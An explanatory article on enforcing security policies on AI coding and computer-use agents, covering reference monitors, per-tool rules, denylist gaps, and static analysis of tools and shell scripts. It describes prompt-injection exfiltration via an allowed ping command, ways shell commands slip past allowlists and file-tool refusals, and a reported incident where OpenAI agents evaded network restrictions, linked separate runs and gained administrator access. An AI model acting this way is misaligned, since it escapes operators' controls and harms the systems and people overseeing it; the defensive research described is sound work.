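# Enforcing security policies on AI agents that can run any program on a computer

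## What does it mean to enforce a security policy on a computer-use agent?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that acts on a computer, either by running commands and programs or by operating the screen, mouse and keyboard. People use such agents to write software, administer servers, sort files and fill in forms. Enforcing a security policy on an agent means using controls outside the model to ensure that certain things never happen while it works, such as a confidential file leaving the machine or a program deleting the customer database. If a program offers only a few operations, a developer can decide whether to allow each one. But an agent with a shell, the text interface through which users type commands, can start any program on the machine and write new ones, so there is no short list of operations to review. Most of the ideas researchers apply to this problem come from operating-system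 security, which has dealt with untrusted programs since the early 1970s.

### From a request to an effect

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a status report to an external site. The model can't send the report itself because it only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) explains that at OpenAI, the model only proposes the call and a separate platform runs it. The harness is the ordinary software that passes requests to tools and returns the results. In an example from *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the model in OpenAI's coding agent Codex names the tool `shell` and supplies the command `cat README.md` with a working directory. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the conversation and queries the model again. It repeats this loop until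 the model replies without a tool call.

For the upload, the command will probably involve `curl`, a common program for transferring data over a network. The shell starts `curl` as a process, a running program with its own memory and, normally, the user's permissions. A process can compute freely inside that memory, but it has to make a system call to open a file or use the network. The Linux man-pages' *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) lists the calls behind an upload of this kind. The process opens the report with `openat`, reads it with `read`, reaches the site with `connect` and transmits the data with `sendto`. The effect, here a disclosure to an outside party, occurs only at the last call.

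A check could sit at any of several points along this path, and each point offers it different information.

| Place of the check | What the check has to go on |
|---|---|
| The model's instructions | Only the model's compliance with a written rule |
| The harness, before the call runs | The tool's name and the text of the command |
| A single tool | The arguments of that tool and no other |
| The kernel, at each system call | The process, the file or network address, the kind of access |
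| A network proxy that all outgoing traffic must pass | The destination and, if the proxy can decrypt the traffic, the content |
| The end of a trial run | The changes that the command made to a disposable copy of the files |

Near the top of the table, a check can read the command but must predict what it will do. Further down, it can observe what the command does, but only as file paths and network addresses, which reveal little about what the user wanted. This mismatch between the terms of a policy and what the enforcing layer can observe is called the semantic gap.

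### Policies and reference monitors

A security policy defines which actions and data flows are allowed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several American universities and other institutions, adds that an authorized user, administrator or developer must set the policy, and that nothing the agent reads during a task may make it more permissive. Under the paper's definition, if a check blocks an action before it runs, no violation has occurred.

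A component called the reference monitor does the blocking. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Until then, the usual defense had been to keep outsiders away from the machine and clear everyone inside to the highest level. That no longer works once a user with a legitimate account, but without full clearance, can write and run programs, because any of those programs may try to access other people's data. Anderson concluded that the defense must be at the point where the system controls the execution of arbitrary programs. There, a monitor checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The list can be pictured as a matrix with a row for each user or program, a column for each file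 or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. An agent with a shell resembles Anderson's malicious user quite closely, because it also has legitimate access and can run any program.

Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that it check every reference, and that it be small enough for people to analyze and test completely. A Honeywell system of the time failed the second requirement, which is now called complete mediation. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the program relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement suspended. Even if the supervisor counted as the mechanism, it failed the third requirement, Anderson pointed out, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions.

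Agents have brought back gaps in mediation. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own guardrails. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* and found that, in one of them, a shell command could write to a path that the file tool had refused. They also conclude that rules written into the prompt meet none of Anderson's three demands, because the model may not follow them, text injected into the same input can override them, and nobody can verify in advance what a neural network will do with them. Prompt rules may still reduce incidents, but they cannot guarantee that a policy is enforced.

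*AgentBouncer* (2026), a paper on judging agents' system calls, defines mediation as intercepting a call before the kernel executes it, so that a denied operation never takes effect. Logs and alarms do not qualify, because nobody can recall a file once it has been sent.

Two more terms from the same tradition are least privilege and the trusted computing base. Least privilege means that a component should hold only the permissions its task requires. A phone app's developer can list those permissions once, but an agent's task changes with every request, which is a large part of why deriving policies is hard. The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for the policy to hold; NIST's glossary defines it as the totality of mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that enforce the policy. In Tether, a monitor from Google DeepMind, it includes the host's kernel, the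 system-call tracer, the layer that holds provisional file changes, the network proxy, the code that interprets the traces, and the software that compiles and verifies the policy. Sistla and colleagues exclude kernel exploits and sandbox escapes from their claims, as is standard in this literature. The exclusion matters because a modern general-purpose kernel is far larger than the supervisor Anderson thought too big to analyze.

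The trusted computing base also includes the policy file and any setting that can switch the monitor off. Li and colleagues found that all three agents could write to their own settings files when approvals were disabled. They did not test whether the agents would then act on the altered settings.

### Why the model counts as untrusted

Harm can start in several ways, the best known of which is prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A hidden prompt in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and then run `ping`, a harmless-looking network test, with the keys included in the target's name. Looking up that name sent the keys to the attacker's server. Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for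 `ping`.

A tool the agent uses can also be malicious. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, report that in February 2026 the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills, add-ons that can include their own programs. Harm can also happen without an attacker, as when a model misreads a request and deletes the wrong folder.

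The remaining possibility is that the model pursues an aim its operators do not share, or pursues a legitimate one by means they would forbid. The position paper's example is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. During internal training and evaluation, with some model-level safeguards off, OpenAI's agents acted without direction from any outsider. They used a shared service for fetching software packages to get around network restrictions and to communicate between runs that were supposed to be separate. They also compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

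Whatever the cause, the secret leaves the machine through the same few system calls. A monitor that checks those calls doesn't need to determine why the agent is making them, and often it couldn't. The position paper therefore treats the model as an operating system treats a process, assuming neither that it will behave well nor that it is hostile. One advantage is that the security argument still holds if the model changes, but a well-behaved model has to work under the same restrictions as a compromised one.

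Tether's threat model assumes an adversary who can make the agent issue any terminal command and has read the full policy, but cannot alter the policy or bypass the monitor. The position paper adds that the model may attack the trusted computing base directly, so every interface the agent can reach has to withstand hostile use.

There are two serious objections to this position. The first is that better-trained models and model-based filters will be enough. The paper acknowledges that these defenses can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that system-level controls take engineering effort and make agents slower and less useful. But it argues that a model's behavior varies with its input, so an attacker who controls part of the input can keep searching for a version that works. The second objection is that a capable enough agent will break out of any confinement, as OpenAI's agents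 did. The paper responds that the confinement in that case violated known principles, because the package service could make unauthorized outbound requests on the agents' behalf. That diagnosis is fair, but it was made after the event, and finding every gap in mediation beforehand is much harder than recognizing one afterwards, especially in large shared services. The paper accepts that such containment is difficult to build and validate.

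The paper lists two more principles. The first, secure information flow, requires that sensitive data not reach places where it does not belong, even through steps that are each permissible. The second is that people are a weak link, because users approve prompts they do not understand and administrators write policies that are too loose. All eleven real attacks the paper classifies involve a failure of information flow, and only three involve a failure of complete mediation, so a monitor can check every action and still let sensitive data leak.

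### The report example

Sistla and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small story. A company keeps an inventory of its servers in a confidential file. The agent may read the file for local checks, and it may upload status reports to an approved outside site. It then does three things:

1. It uploads the status report, which contains nothing sensitive.
2. It copies the inventory over the report, so that the file keeps its name but now holds the inventory.
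3. It runs the upload command again, character for character the same as before.

The first upload should pass and the second should not.

A fixed version of Anderson's matrix cannot produce that result. The agent needs permission to read the inventory, write the report file and send the report to the site, and together those permissions allow every step of the leak. Removing any one of them would stop the leak, but it would also stop the local checks, the writing of reports or the uploads. A rule that checks only the command's text cannot distinguish the leak from a permitted upload, because the two upload commands are identical. A proxy that scans outgoing content might recognize the inventory, though compressing the file first would probably defeat a simple scan.

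The two uploads differ because of the copy made between them. To decide the case correctly, a monitor has to track data from one command to the next and determine what each command does before its effects become permanent, for example by running it provisionally. The agent's motive doesn't matter. The copy might have come from an injected instruction or from a clumsy script that reused a file name.

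### Harm prevented and work preserved

Any scheme needs two measurements, one for attacks and one for harmless work, because a monitor could score perfectly on either alone by blocking everything or allowing everything. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their harmful effect. Some papers instead report adversarial recall, the share of harmful runs that the monitor catches. If every attack the monitor misses succeeds, recall is one minus the attack success rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions or runs that the monitor wrongly blocks.

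A monitor's false-positive rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per action or per run. Suppose a monitor wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless actions, and a task needs 50 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block during the task is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 percent, so a study could accurately report either figure for the same monitor. Sistla and colleagues count whole runs, which they call trajectories, and their main results cover only the runs whose actions Tether can trace. Rates from different studies are comparable only if both the unit and the exclusions match. Even comparable rates don't measure how much a block disrupts the work, since an agent may find another permissible route in seconds or abandon the task.

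Low attack success rates need careful interpretation too, because an attack can fail for reasons unrelated to the monitor. When Li and colleagues tested whether agents would contact an internal host, the model running in Claude Code did not try in any of five runs, although a scripted test showed that its shell could reach the host. The researchers therefore counted a block only after confirming that the agent had attempted the action. They also note that a handful of trials establishes little, since five successes out of five are statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 57 percent.

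Anderson had a related complaint about the "tiger teams" that the military used to break into its own computers. A team could show that a system was insecure by finding a way in, but failing to find one didn't show that the system was secure.

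## Why do lists of allowed tools and rules for each tool break down?

Coding agents mostly enforce policy in the harness, with per-tool rules that allow or refuse a call based on its name and arguments. These rules work well for an agent with a couple of dozen narrow functions and predictable tasks, but badly for an agent with a shell. The problem comes more from how operating systems run programs than from careless rule-writing.

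### How current rule systems work

The simplest policy lists the tools an agent may call, for example allowing `read_calendar` but not `send_money`. A shell is a single tool that can run any program, so coding agents also apply rules to the text of each command. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a denylist blocks some commands, an allowlist lets others run without asking, and everything else goes to the user or, in some newer products, to a language model to decide. Each rule is a pattern that is compared with the command's text. For example, `cat *.env*` matches `cat` commands that print a file with `.env` in its name, where developers often keep passwords.

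The default lists in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) are fairly typical. The harness blocks `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, `sudo`, which runs a command as administrator, and `git push`, which publishes code changes. It runs `ls`, `cat` and `git status` without asking, and requires approval for any command on neither list. The program-repair system in *FailureMem* (2026) blocks about twenty named commands and the symbols that redirect output into a file, in an attempt to make its shell read-only.

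Products differ in how they parse the command string. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) examined eight coding agents as they stood in November 2026. Roo Code compares the beginning of a command with allowed and denied prefixes, OpenCode uses wildcard patterns, and OpenAI's Codex combines prefix rules with a classifier for dangerous commands and an operating-system sandbox. After approval, all eight pass the original string to a shell, which parses it from scratch.

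Developers can often add their own rules through a hook, which is code that the harness calls before it runs a tool. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) describes a hook that receives the tool's name, its arguments and context such as earlier calls. The hook returns one of four decisions: allow the call, deny it, require approval, or transform it, for instance by removing a secret.

Rule languages make such checks easier to write and review. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) built one, AgentSpec, for the LangChain agent framework. Each rule consists of a trigger, some checks and an enforcement. One example triggers on a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so makes the agent wait for the user's confirmation. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the model re-examine its plan. AgentSpec hooks into the agent's loop at three points: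 before an action, after its result comes back, and when the agent declares the task finished. The checks are ordinary Python functions that receive the user's request and the agent's history, so a rule can take earlier steps into account.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) fits rules more closely to the task. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. These conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match text patterns. When the agent calls a tool, Progent checks the forbid rules for that tool, then the allow rules, and refuses the call if no rule matches. After a refusal, the agent normally gets an error message and can try another way.

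A language model drafts the policy from the user's request and revises it as results come in. In the paper's running example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The search shows that the list requires reading recent messages and posting a summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for those tools. One of the messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, but the call to `send_email` fails because no rule allows it.

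The injected text might also fool the model that drafts the rules. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one, using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be satisfied. If the current policy already allows every tool call that the new one would allow, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow without approval, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

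### Where they work well

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, Slack, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, the attack success rate fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. The figures come from a revised version of a paper first posted in April 2025, and they assume a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. With updates switched off, the initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5 percent. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, cite figures from the same evaluation showing that the share of tasks completed fell slightly without an attack, from 79.4 to 76.3 percent, and rose under attack, from 54.0 to 61.3 percent.

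AgentSpec did well under similar conditions, with a simulated robot whose actions came from a fixed list such as "pick", "open" and "pour". Without rules, the robot carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, and did so 79 percent of the time in one of them. Wang and colleagues wrote rules for those hazards, which took milliseconds to check. With the rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions and completed 54.3 percent of safe tasks, down from 58.6 percent.

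In both cases each function has one kind of effect, and its arguments describe that effect, such as the recipient of a message, the amount of a payment, or the object to pour water on. Someone writing rules can go through every function on the list. The decisions are also predictable, because the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer.

Later tests show that a closed list is not quite enough. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 60 tasks that require them to change their plans as they learn more. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. AgentDyn's tasks also take about twice as many steps as AgentDojo's and offer more tools. Progent still stopped nearly all attacks, but with Progent in place GPT-4o completed hardly any of the work.

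| Benchmark, with GPT-4o | Average tools per task | Tasks completed without attack: no defense → Progent | Attack success rate: no defense → Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 19.9 | 79.4% → 76.3% | 39.9% → 1.0% |
| AgentDyn | 33.3 | 53.3% → 6.7% | 37.8% → 1.7% |

According to Li, Wen and colleagues, Progent had trouble assigning accurate permissions over the larger toolset, and the errors accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool. The low attack success rate is therefore less impressive than it looks, because an agent with so few tools can do little harm. The loss was smaller with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose task completion fell from 51.7 to 25.0 percent. Some caution about the comparison is warranted because the benchmark paper cites Progent under an earlier title, so the revised system may behave differently, and because three of that paper's authors also wrote a competing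 defense, DRIFT. But DRIFT kept only 30 percent of tasks with GPT-4o, and *DRIFT* (2025) acknowledges that all the defenses it compared perform poorly on AgentDyn.

Per-tool rules suit agents that have a fixed set of typed functions and tasks whose needs are mostly foreseeable. Examples are a banking assistant that can look up balances and pay registered payees, and a support agent that can read an order and issue a refund up to a limit. Such an agent can still write some code. One interface compared in *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) lets the model write a restricted Python program that loops over and combines the approved functions, but gives it no shell or other way to act. Per-tool rules no longer suit an agent once one of its functions accepts arbitrary code. They also don't suit agents that work through a screen, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen.

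Progent's tests with real agent products do not show that the result holds for shells. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to OpenHands, a coding agent, and to several agent frameworks, and the attack success rate stayed around 1 percent. But the agents used AgentDojo's functions, which the researchers had moved to external tool servers. They note that the version of Progent they used with OpenHands cannot protect built-in tools that bypass those servers.

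### A shell is one tool with every effect

A shell or Python interpreter takes a program as its argument. AgentSpec lists more than a dozen events for the robot, one for each kind of action, but only one for the code agent, the start of the Python interpreter. Enforcement for the code agent therefore depends on a check that reads the program's text. To detect file deletion, Wang and colleagues suggest looking for a relevant command in the code, such as `os.system("rm")`. They concede that analyzing how data flows through the program would make some of their checks more accurate.

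*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) tested how much a shell undermines a list of allowed tools. The study took one coding-agent session with 43 tools visible at the start and sorted their declared effects into ten classes. Five classes remained reachable through the shell after every other tool that declared the effect was removed. Removing only the shell eliminated one class, the reading of secrets from the environment, because other named tools covered the rest. One session is a small sample, and tools may have effects they don't declare, but the result illustrates why removing tools from a list may do little to limit what an agent can do.

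The same problem makes Progent's guarantee meaningless if a policy allows arbitrary shell commands. The set *A(P)* contains calls, not their effects. Once it includes a call that can run any program, the policy can lose other functions at every later step without preventing anything, because the agent can still use that call to produce the same effects.

One remedy is to treat interpreters specially. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges many requests in place of the user, has a built-in list of interpreters, shells and commands that run package scripts. A user's own allowlist cannot silently approve anything on that list. This precaution is sensible, but it requires a complete list of programs that can run other programs, and Chen and Lin found that the built-in list is incomplete.

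### Many commands have the same effect

Suppose a policy says the agent must not delete files. On Linux, a file's name disappears from its folder when a process makes the system call `unlink` or `unlinkat`. The command `rm` makes one of those calls, but so does a file manager, a Python script that deletes its temporary files, a version-control command that switches to an older copy of a project, and a build tool that clears out old results. A rule against `rm` doesn't stop the others. A process can also destroy a file's data while leaving its name in place, by cutting the file to zero length or renaming another file over it. A policy that protects the data therefore has to cover either a handful of system calls or a very large number of commands.

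Chen and Lin measured how incomplete denylists are. They collected 1,709 denylists, with 13,332 rules, from GitHub projects that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. A language model proposed commands that might perform one of seven file operations, such as reading, writing or deleting, and they ran each command in a sandbox on specially marked files to confirm its effect. They counted a list as incomplete for an operation if it blocked at least one command that performs the operation but missed another. Depending on the operation, between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists were incomplete. To block an operation fully on a standard Debian Linux installation, the lists would have needed on average 54 more commands for deleting files, 217 for reading them and 3 for changing their permissions. These are minimum figures, because the model may not have proposed every command and many machines have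 more software installed.

Longer lists would help only up to a point. In the study, less popular commands were more likely to slip through, which suggests that the people writing the lists didn't know about them. But commands that can perform several operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for single-purpose commands. Chen and Lin infer that list writers leave out the versatile commands deliberately, because people need them for ordinary work. Adding them would close the gap but also block that work.

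A command on neither the denylist nor the allowlist still needs approval from the user or a model. Chen and Lin consider this weak protection, citing Claude Code data showing that users accept 93 percent of requests. Most requests are presumably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show that users approve harmful commands, but it does suggest that a rare harmful request arrives among many harmless ones. An allowlist that refuses everything else avoids this problem, because leaving a command off the list then causes an inconvenience instead of a loss.

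### The same command can have different effects

Allowlists have the opposite weakness, because a familiar command may do something the list's author never considered. Li found that all eight coding agents tested let supposedly read-only programs write files or start other programs when given certain arguments. This happened in 9 to 47 of the 55 test cases, depending on the agent. A real example is the Claude Code attack in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which used an allowed network diagnostic command to send data out.

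Rules can check a tool's arguments as well as its name, but the harm may lie in the contents of a request. Singh and Srinivasa studied an agent that had to send a status report to an approved service. An injected instruction told it to include a secret in the same request. A rule that checks only the destination would allow the request with or without the secret, because the address is the same. The researchers then added a check that refused any request containing a complete line from the secret file. It separated harmful requests from harmless ones in their first set of tasks, but two attacks in a larger set got past it by sending only part of a line. In another small test, requiring the report to match an approved text exactly blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate reports because their formatting was slightly different. Allowing for formatting differences fixed that.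 The experiments all used one model and tasks the researchers had written themselves, so they show how such rules can fail but not how often.

Much of what a command does may not appear in its text. For example, `npm test` runs whatever test script a JavaScript project's configuration file names, and editing that project is usually the agent's job. The same command can run a harmless test suite at first and, after an edit, a script that deletes a database. The script can also start other programs through system calls, without returning to the harness for approval. The shell tool's description in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* recommends the tool for running tests but warns that the harness does not track which files the shell touched. A harness could refuse to run tests, but a coding agent that cannot test its work is much less useful.

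Checks inside individual tools leave another gap. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li et al.) reports a file write that the file tool refused but that succeeded through the shell, because the restriction applied to the file tool, not to the process.

### Harmless calls can add up to harm

*ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of two ordinary tools, one that reads records from a database and one that updates projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each tool seems safe when reviewed alone, because the database tool doesn't send anything outside and the GitHub tool doesn't read sensitive records. But an agent with both tools can read sensitive records with the first and publish them with the second.

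Some rule systems can handle this. ToolGuardian declares what each tool can do and keeps rules about combinations, so it admits both tools and then refuses the harmful sequence at runtime. AgentSpec's checks also have access to earlier steps. But such rules work when each tool has a short, accurate description, and a shell's description would have to include both reading sensitive data and sending data out. A rule about combinations could then either forbid nearly everything after the first command or ignore what the shell does. In the server-inventory example, the agent read, copied and uploaded files with the same tool, so a list of its calls by name would contain only "shell" three times.

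### The tools change during the task

To write a rule for each tool, somebody has to know the tools in advance. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, argue that nobody can declare an agent's permissions at deployment if it discovers the services it needs while working. In the session examined in *Reachability, Not Observation*, 100 tools were missing from the initial list because they became available only later. A policy based on tool names would have needed 100 new entries or would have refused all the new tools. The initial tools already covered all ten classes of effect, so a policy based on effects would have needed no change.

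Agents also write their own tools. One setup in *Is Bash All You Need?* gives the agent a shell and a persistent folder, and encourages it to save reusable programs there for later tasks. Refusing program names that aren't on the list doesn't prevent the agent from running these programs, because it can run them through an interpreter that the list allows.

### How far stricter rules can go

Better engineering can fix some of this. Li built ShellPlan, a much stricter checker that accepts only a limited part of the shell's language. It translates a command once into a list of programs and arguments, checks the arguments against a specification of what each program may do, and starts the programs directly. No shell reads the command a second time, so the checker and the shell cannot interpret it differently. ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 attack commands. In trials with ten models, none of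 90 attacks succeeded, compared with 62 of 90 without a guard. The checks took a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task.

Across all ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with the guard and 93 without it. Most of the drop came from smaller models, and six frontier models finished all 36 standard development tasks. Li's result is good evidence that rules can control familiar programs much more tightly than current products do. But the proof covers only programs with a specification, and the threat model excludes confidentiality, so the result does not address an agent that reads a secret file and sends it somewhere.

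Specifications also have to be correct, and more programs mean more chances to get one wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies. *Per-Attack Blocking Hides Catalog Vulnerability* (2026) compares a catalog of separately written policies to a chain, which fails if any link does. If each of 100 entries is correct with probability 0.99, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Real errors are probably not independent, since the same person may misunderstand several tools in the same way. Even so, a catalog can have a high average score per tool and still contain at least one hole that an attacker can use.

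This approach has a more basic problem with interpreters. A specification for `ls` can bound what the program will do from its arguments because its behavior is fixed, but a specification for Python would have to cover every program that Python can run, including one the agent wrote a minute ago. To decide whether that program is safe before it starts, a checker has to examine the code.

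## Can a tool's effects be worked out before it runs?

A developer could have software derive rules from each tool's code instead of writing them by hand. Tool descriptions are easier to read than code but often wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,200 Python tools built for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents find and call tools on outside servers. A language model compared descriptions with code and found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.9 percent. About a quarter of these were undeclared side effects, such as an unannounced file change or upload. Another 2,170 tools had no description. Human reviewers found 8 false alarms among 200 flagged tools and 5 missed mismatches among 200 that had passed. Because far more tools passed than were flagged, the true number of mismatches is probably higher.

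### What static analysis can know

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. To find a tool's effects, an analyzer starts at the function the agent calls, traces every call that function could lead to, and notes each place where the code could access a file or the network. It has to consider every path through the code and every possible input.

No checker can predict the effects of every program exactly. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will delete a file. If a line that deletes a file were added to the end of a program that only calculates, the new program would delete the file only if the calculation finished, so the checker could also tell whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Any real checker therefore gets some programs wrong or gives no answer for them. A checker used for security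 should report every effect a program could have, even if that includes some it never will have. This is called over-approximation, and it produces false positives.

For most tools, missing information is a bigger obstacle than Turing's proof. If a function writes to whatever path the agent supplies, a cautious analysis has to assume that it could write anywhere. Network addresses can be just as hard to determine. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a malicious Google Maps tool that assembles an attacker's address from lists of character codes while it runs. Searching the code for the address would find nothing. A thorough analyzer could still work it out, because the character codes are all in the code, but not if the tool downloaded the address from a server.

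Shell commands are particularly hard to predict because the shell rewrites each line before running it. These two lines come from an updater for Valve's gaming service Steam, where hundreds of other lines separated them:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is meant to store the old installation's folder in the variable `STEAMROOT`, and the second to delete that folder. The first line takes the name used to start the script, cuts it at the last slash, enters the resulting folder and records its path. If the script starts as `/opt/steam/update.sh`, the variable becomes `/opt/steam`. If it starts as plain `update.sh`, there is no slash to cut at, so the script tries to enter a folder called `update.sh` and fails. The variable stays empty, and the second line tries to delete everything under `/`, the top of the file system. In a case reported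 in 2015, this command erased everything the user had permission to delete. Nobody could tell from the `rm` line alone what it would delete.

### Combining analysis with small sandboxes

In *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (2026), Adam, Lu and colleagues at Brown University propose using static analysis to establish what it can about a tool's effects and checking the rest at run time. Their example is a tool called `write_file`, which is described as writing content to a file at a given path. Its code also sends the tool's name and the content's size to a metrics service. That may be acceptable for an open-source project, but a company with secret code may want nothing to leave the machine.

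The analysis looks for calls to library functions with known effects, such as the standard functions for writing a file or opening a network connection. Adam and colleagues prefer library functions to system calls because the system call `write` can send data to a file, a network connection or another program. If a tool makes system calls directly, the analyzer should reject it or record a very broad effect.

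The analyzer then produces a synopsis, a summary of which inputs can reach which effects. For `write_file`, the synopsis records that the path and the content both influence a file write, and that the content also influences a network write. The network write entry reveals the undisclosed metrics.

A synopsis is too coarse for a policy such as "write only inside the workspace", because the path could be anything. The tool's developer wraps the file write in a small sandbox, in effect a replacement library function that also takes a list of permitted paths and refuses all others. The list is passed with each call, so two users of the same server can have different limits. A developer might forget a sandbox or ignore the settings, so a second analysis verifies that effects go through sandboxes and that nothing in the tool can alter the settings.

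The harness, on the user's side, makes the decision. The server sends the synopsis when the harness connects, and the harness compares it with the current policy before each call. For an ordinary edit, the harness can allow `write_file` and limit writes to the workspace. The metrics call still runs without a sandbox, so the harness refuses the tool when the session involves sensitive code. For a remote server, the harness also needs proof that the code running there is the code the analyzer read. The design relies on remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies which program is running, but the prototype does not include it.

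Adam and colleagues built the prototype for tools written in Rust and tried it on an existing third-party server for programming tasks. They recorded agent sessions and replayed them under four kinds of protection. There were three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version:

- The agent saves a key in a project file and edits the user's shell settings. In the harmful version, it guesses the wrong folder for the key.
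- The agent works on open-source and proprietary code through the same server. In the harmful version, the file tool sends out metrics.
- The agent copies a configuration file into a project and publishes the project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contains a secret key.

| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
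| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Static analysis alone blocked the harmless version of the first scenario because it could not rule out writes to forbidden folders. The fixed sandbox blocked it too, because its policy never allows changes to shell settings, even when the user asks for them.

Replaying six sessions can show that the parts work together, but not how often the design would fail. The prototype's policies also came from an oracle that already had correct information about what the user intended and which data was sensitive. In the GitHub scenario, the analyzer could not inspect the internals of the `git` command, and the protection came from controls applied while the command ran.

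A language model can also read the code, which takes less effort and works for any programming language. Bühler and colleagues had one model draft five lists of required permissions for each of 296 popular MCP servers, and a second model merge them. For 48 servers, they compared the merged lists with lists written by people. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions and matched completely for 28 servers. The paper also reports 80.9 percent accuracy as judged by the servers' developers, but most of the 96 developers contacted never replied, and the figure appears to be based on 17 acceptances and 4 rejections.

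Of the 29 disagreements with the human lists, 23 were permissions that the model left out. As with any allowlist, an omission breaks the tool but doesn't endanger the user. The other six were extra permissions, which are more dangerous. Adam and colleagues want the analysis to be deterministic and free of language models, so that safety guarantees can depend on it. That seems right for code from an untrusted author, who could write it to mislead a model.

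### Predicting what a shell script will do

The Brown analyzer stops where a tool hands work to the shell. To go further, an analyzer needs an exact account of how the shell interprets each line. The POSIX standard, which defines how Unix-like systems should behave, describes this in prose. *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (Greenberg and Blatt, 2019) turns that description into a mathematical definition that also runs as a working shell. In the paper's tests, this shell followed the standard more closely than any of seven existing shells.

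*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects* (Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with SaSh, an analyzer that looks for harmful mistakes in shell scripts. SaSh uses symbolic execution, stepping through the script with symbols in place of unknown values and recording what must be true on each path. For the Steam updater, it splits the analysis where the script tries to enter the folder. The variable holds a folder name on one path and is empty on the other. A solver then confirms that the `rm` line deletes everything under `/` when the variable is empty. SaSh found the bug in the full 450-line script in 4.8 seconds. It gave no such warning for a corrected version that first checks whether the variable is empty.

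SaSh cannot look inside programs such as `rm`, so it relies on specifications, written by hand by the researchers, of what each command expects and what it changes if it succeeds. SaSh also keeps a simple model of the file system that records whether each path is a file, a folder or deleted, and whether it has been read. This lets it warn when a script overwrites a file that nothing has read yet. For text that the shell will fill in later, SaSh tracks only the known beginning and end and how many separate words could result. The word count matters because a folder name containing a space can turn one deletion into two.

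The main test used 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs. Six came from incidents involving Claude, including two in which the agent wiped a user's home folder. SaSh found 115 of the bugs, 97 of them within a second, and gave none of these warnings once the bugs were fixed. ShellCheck, a popular tool that searches scripts for suspicious patterns, found 42. SaSh also found 70 new bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes, and by the time of writing the maintainers had accepted 27 fixes.

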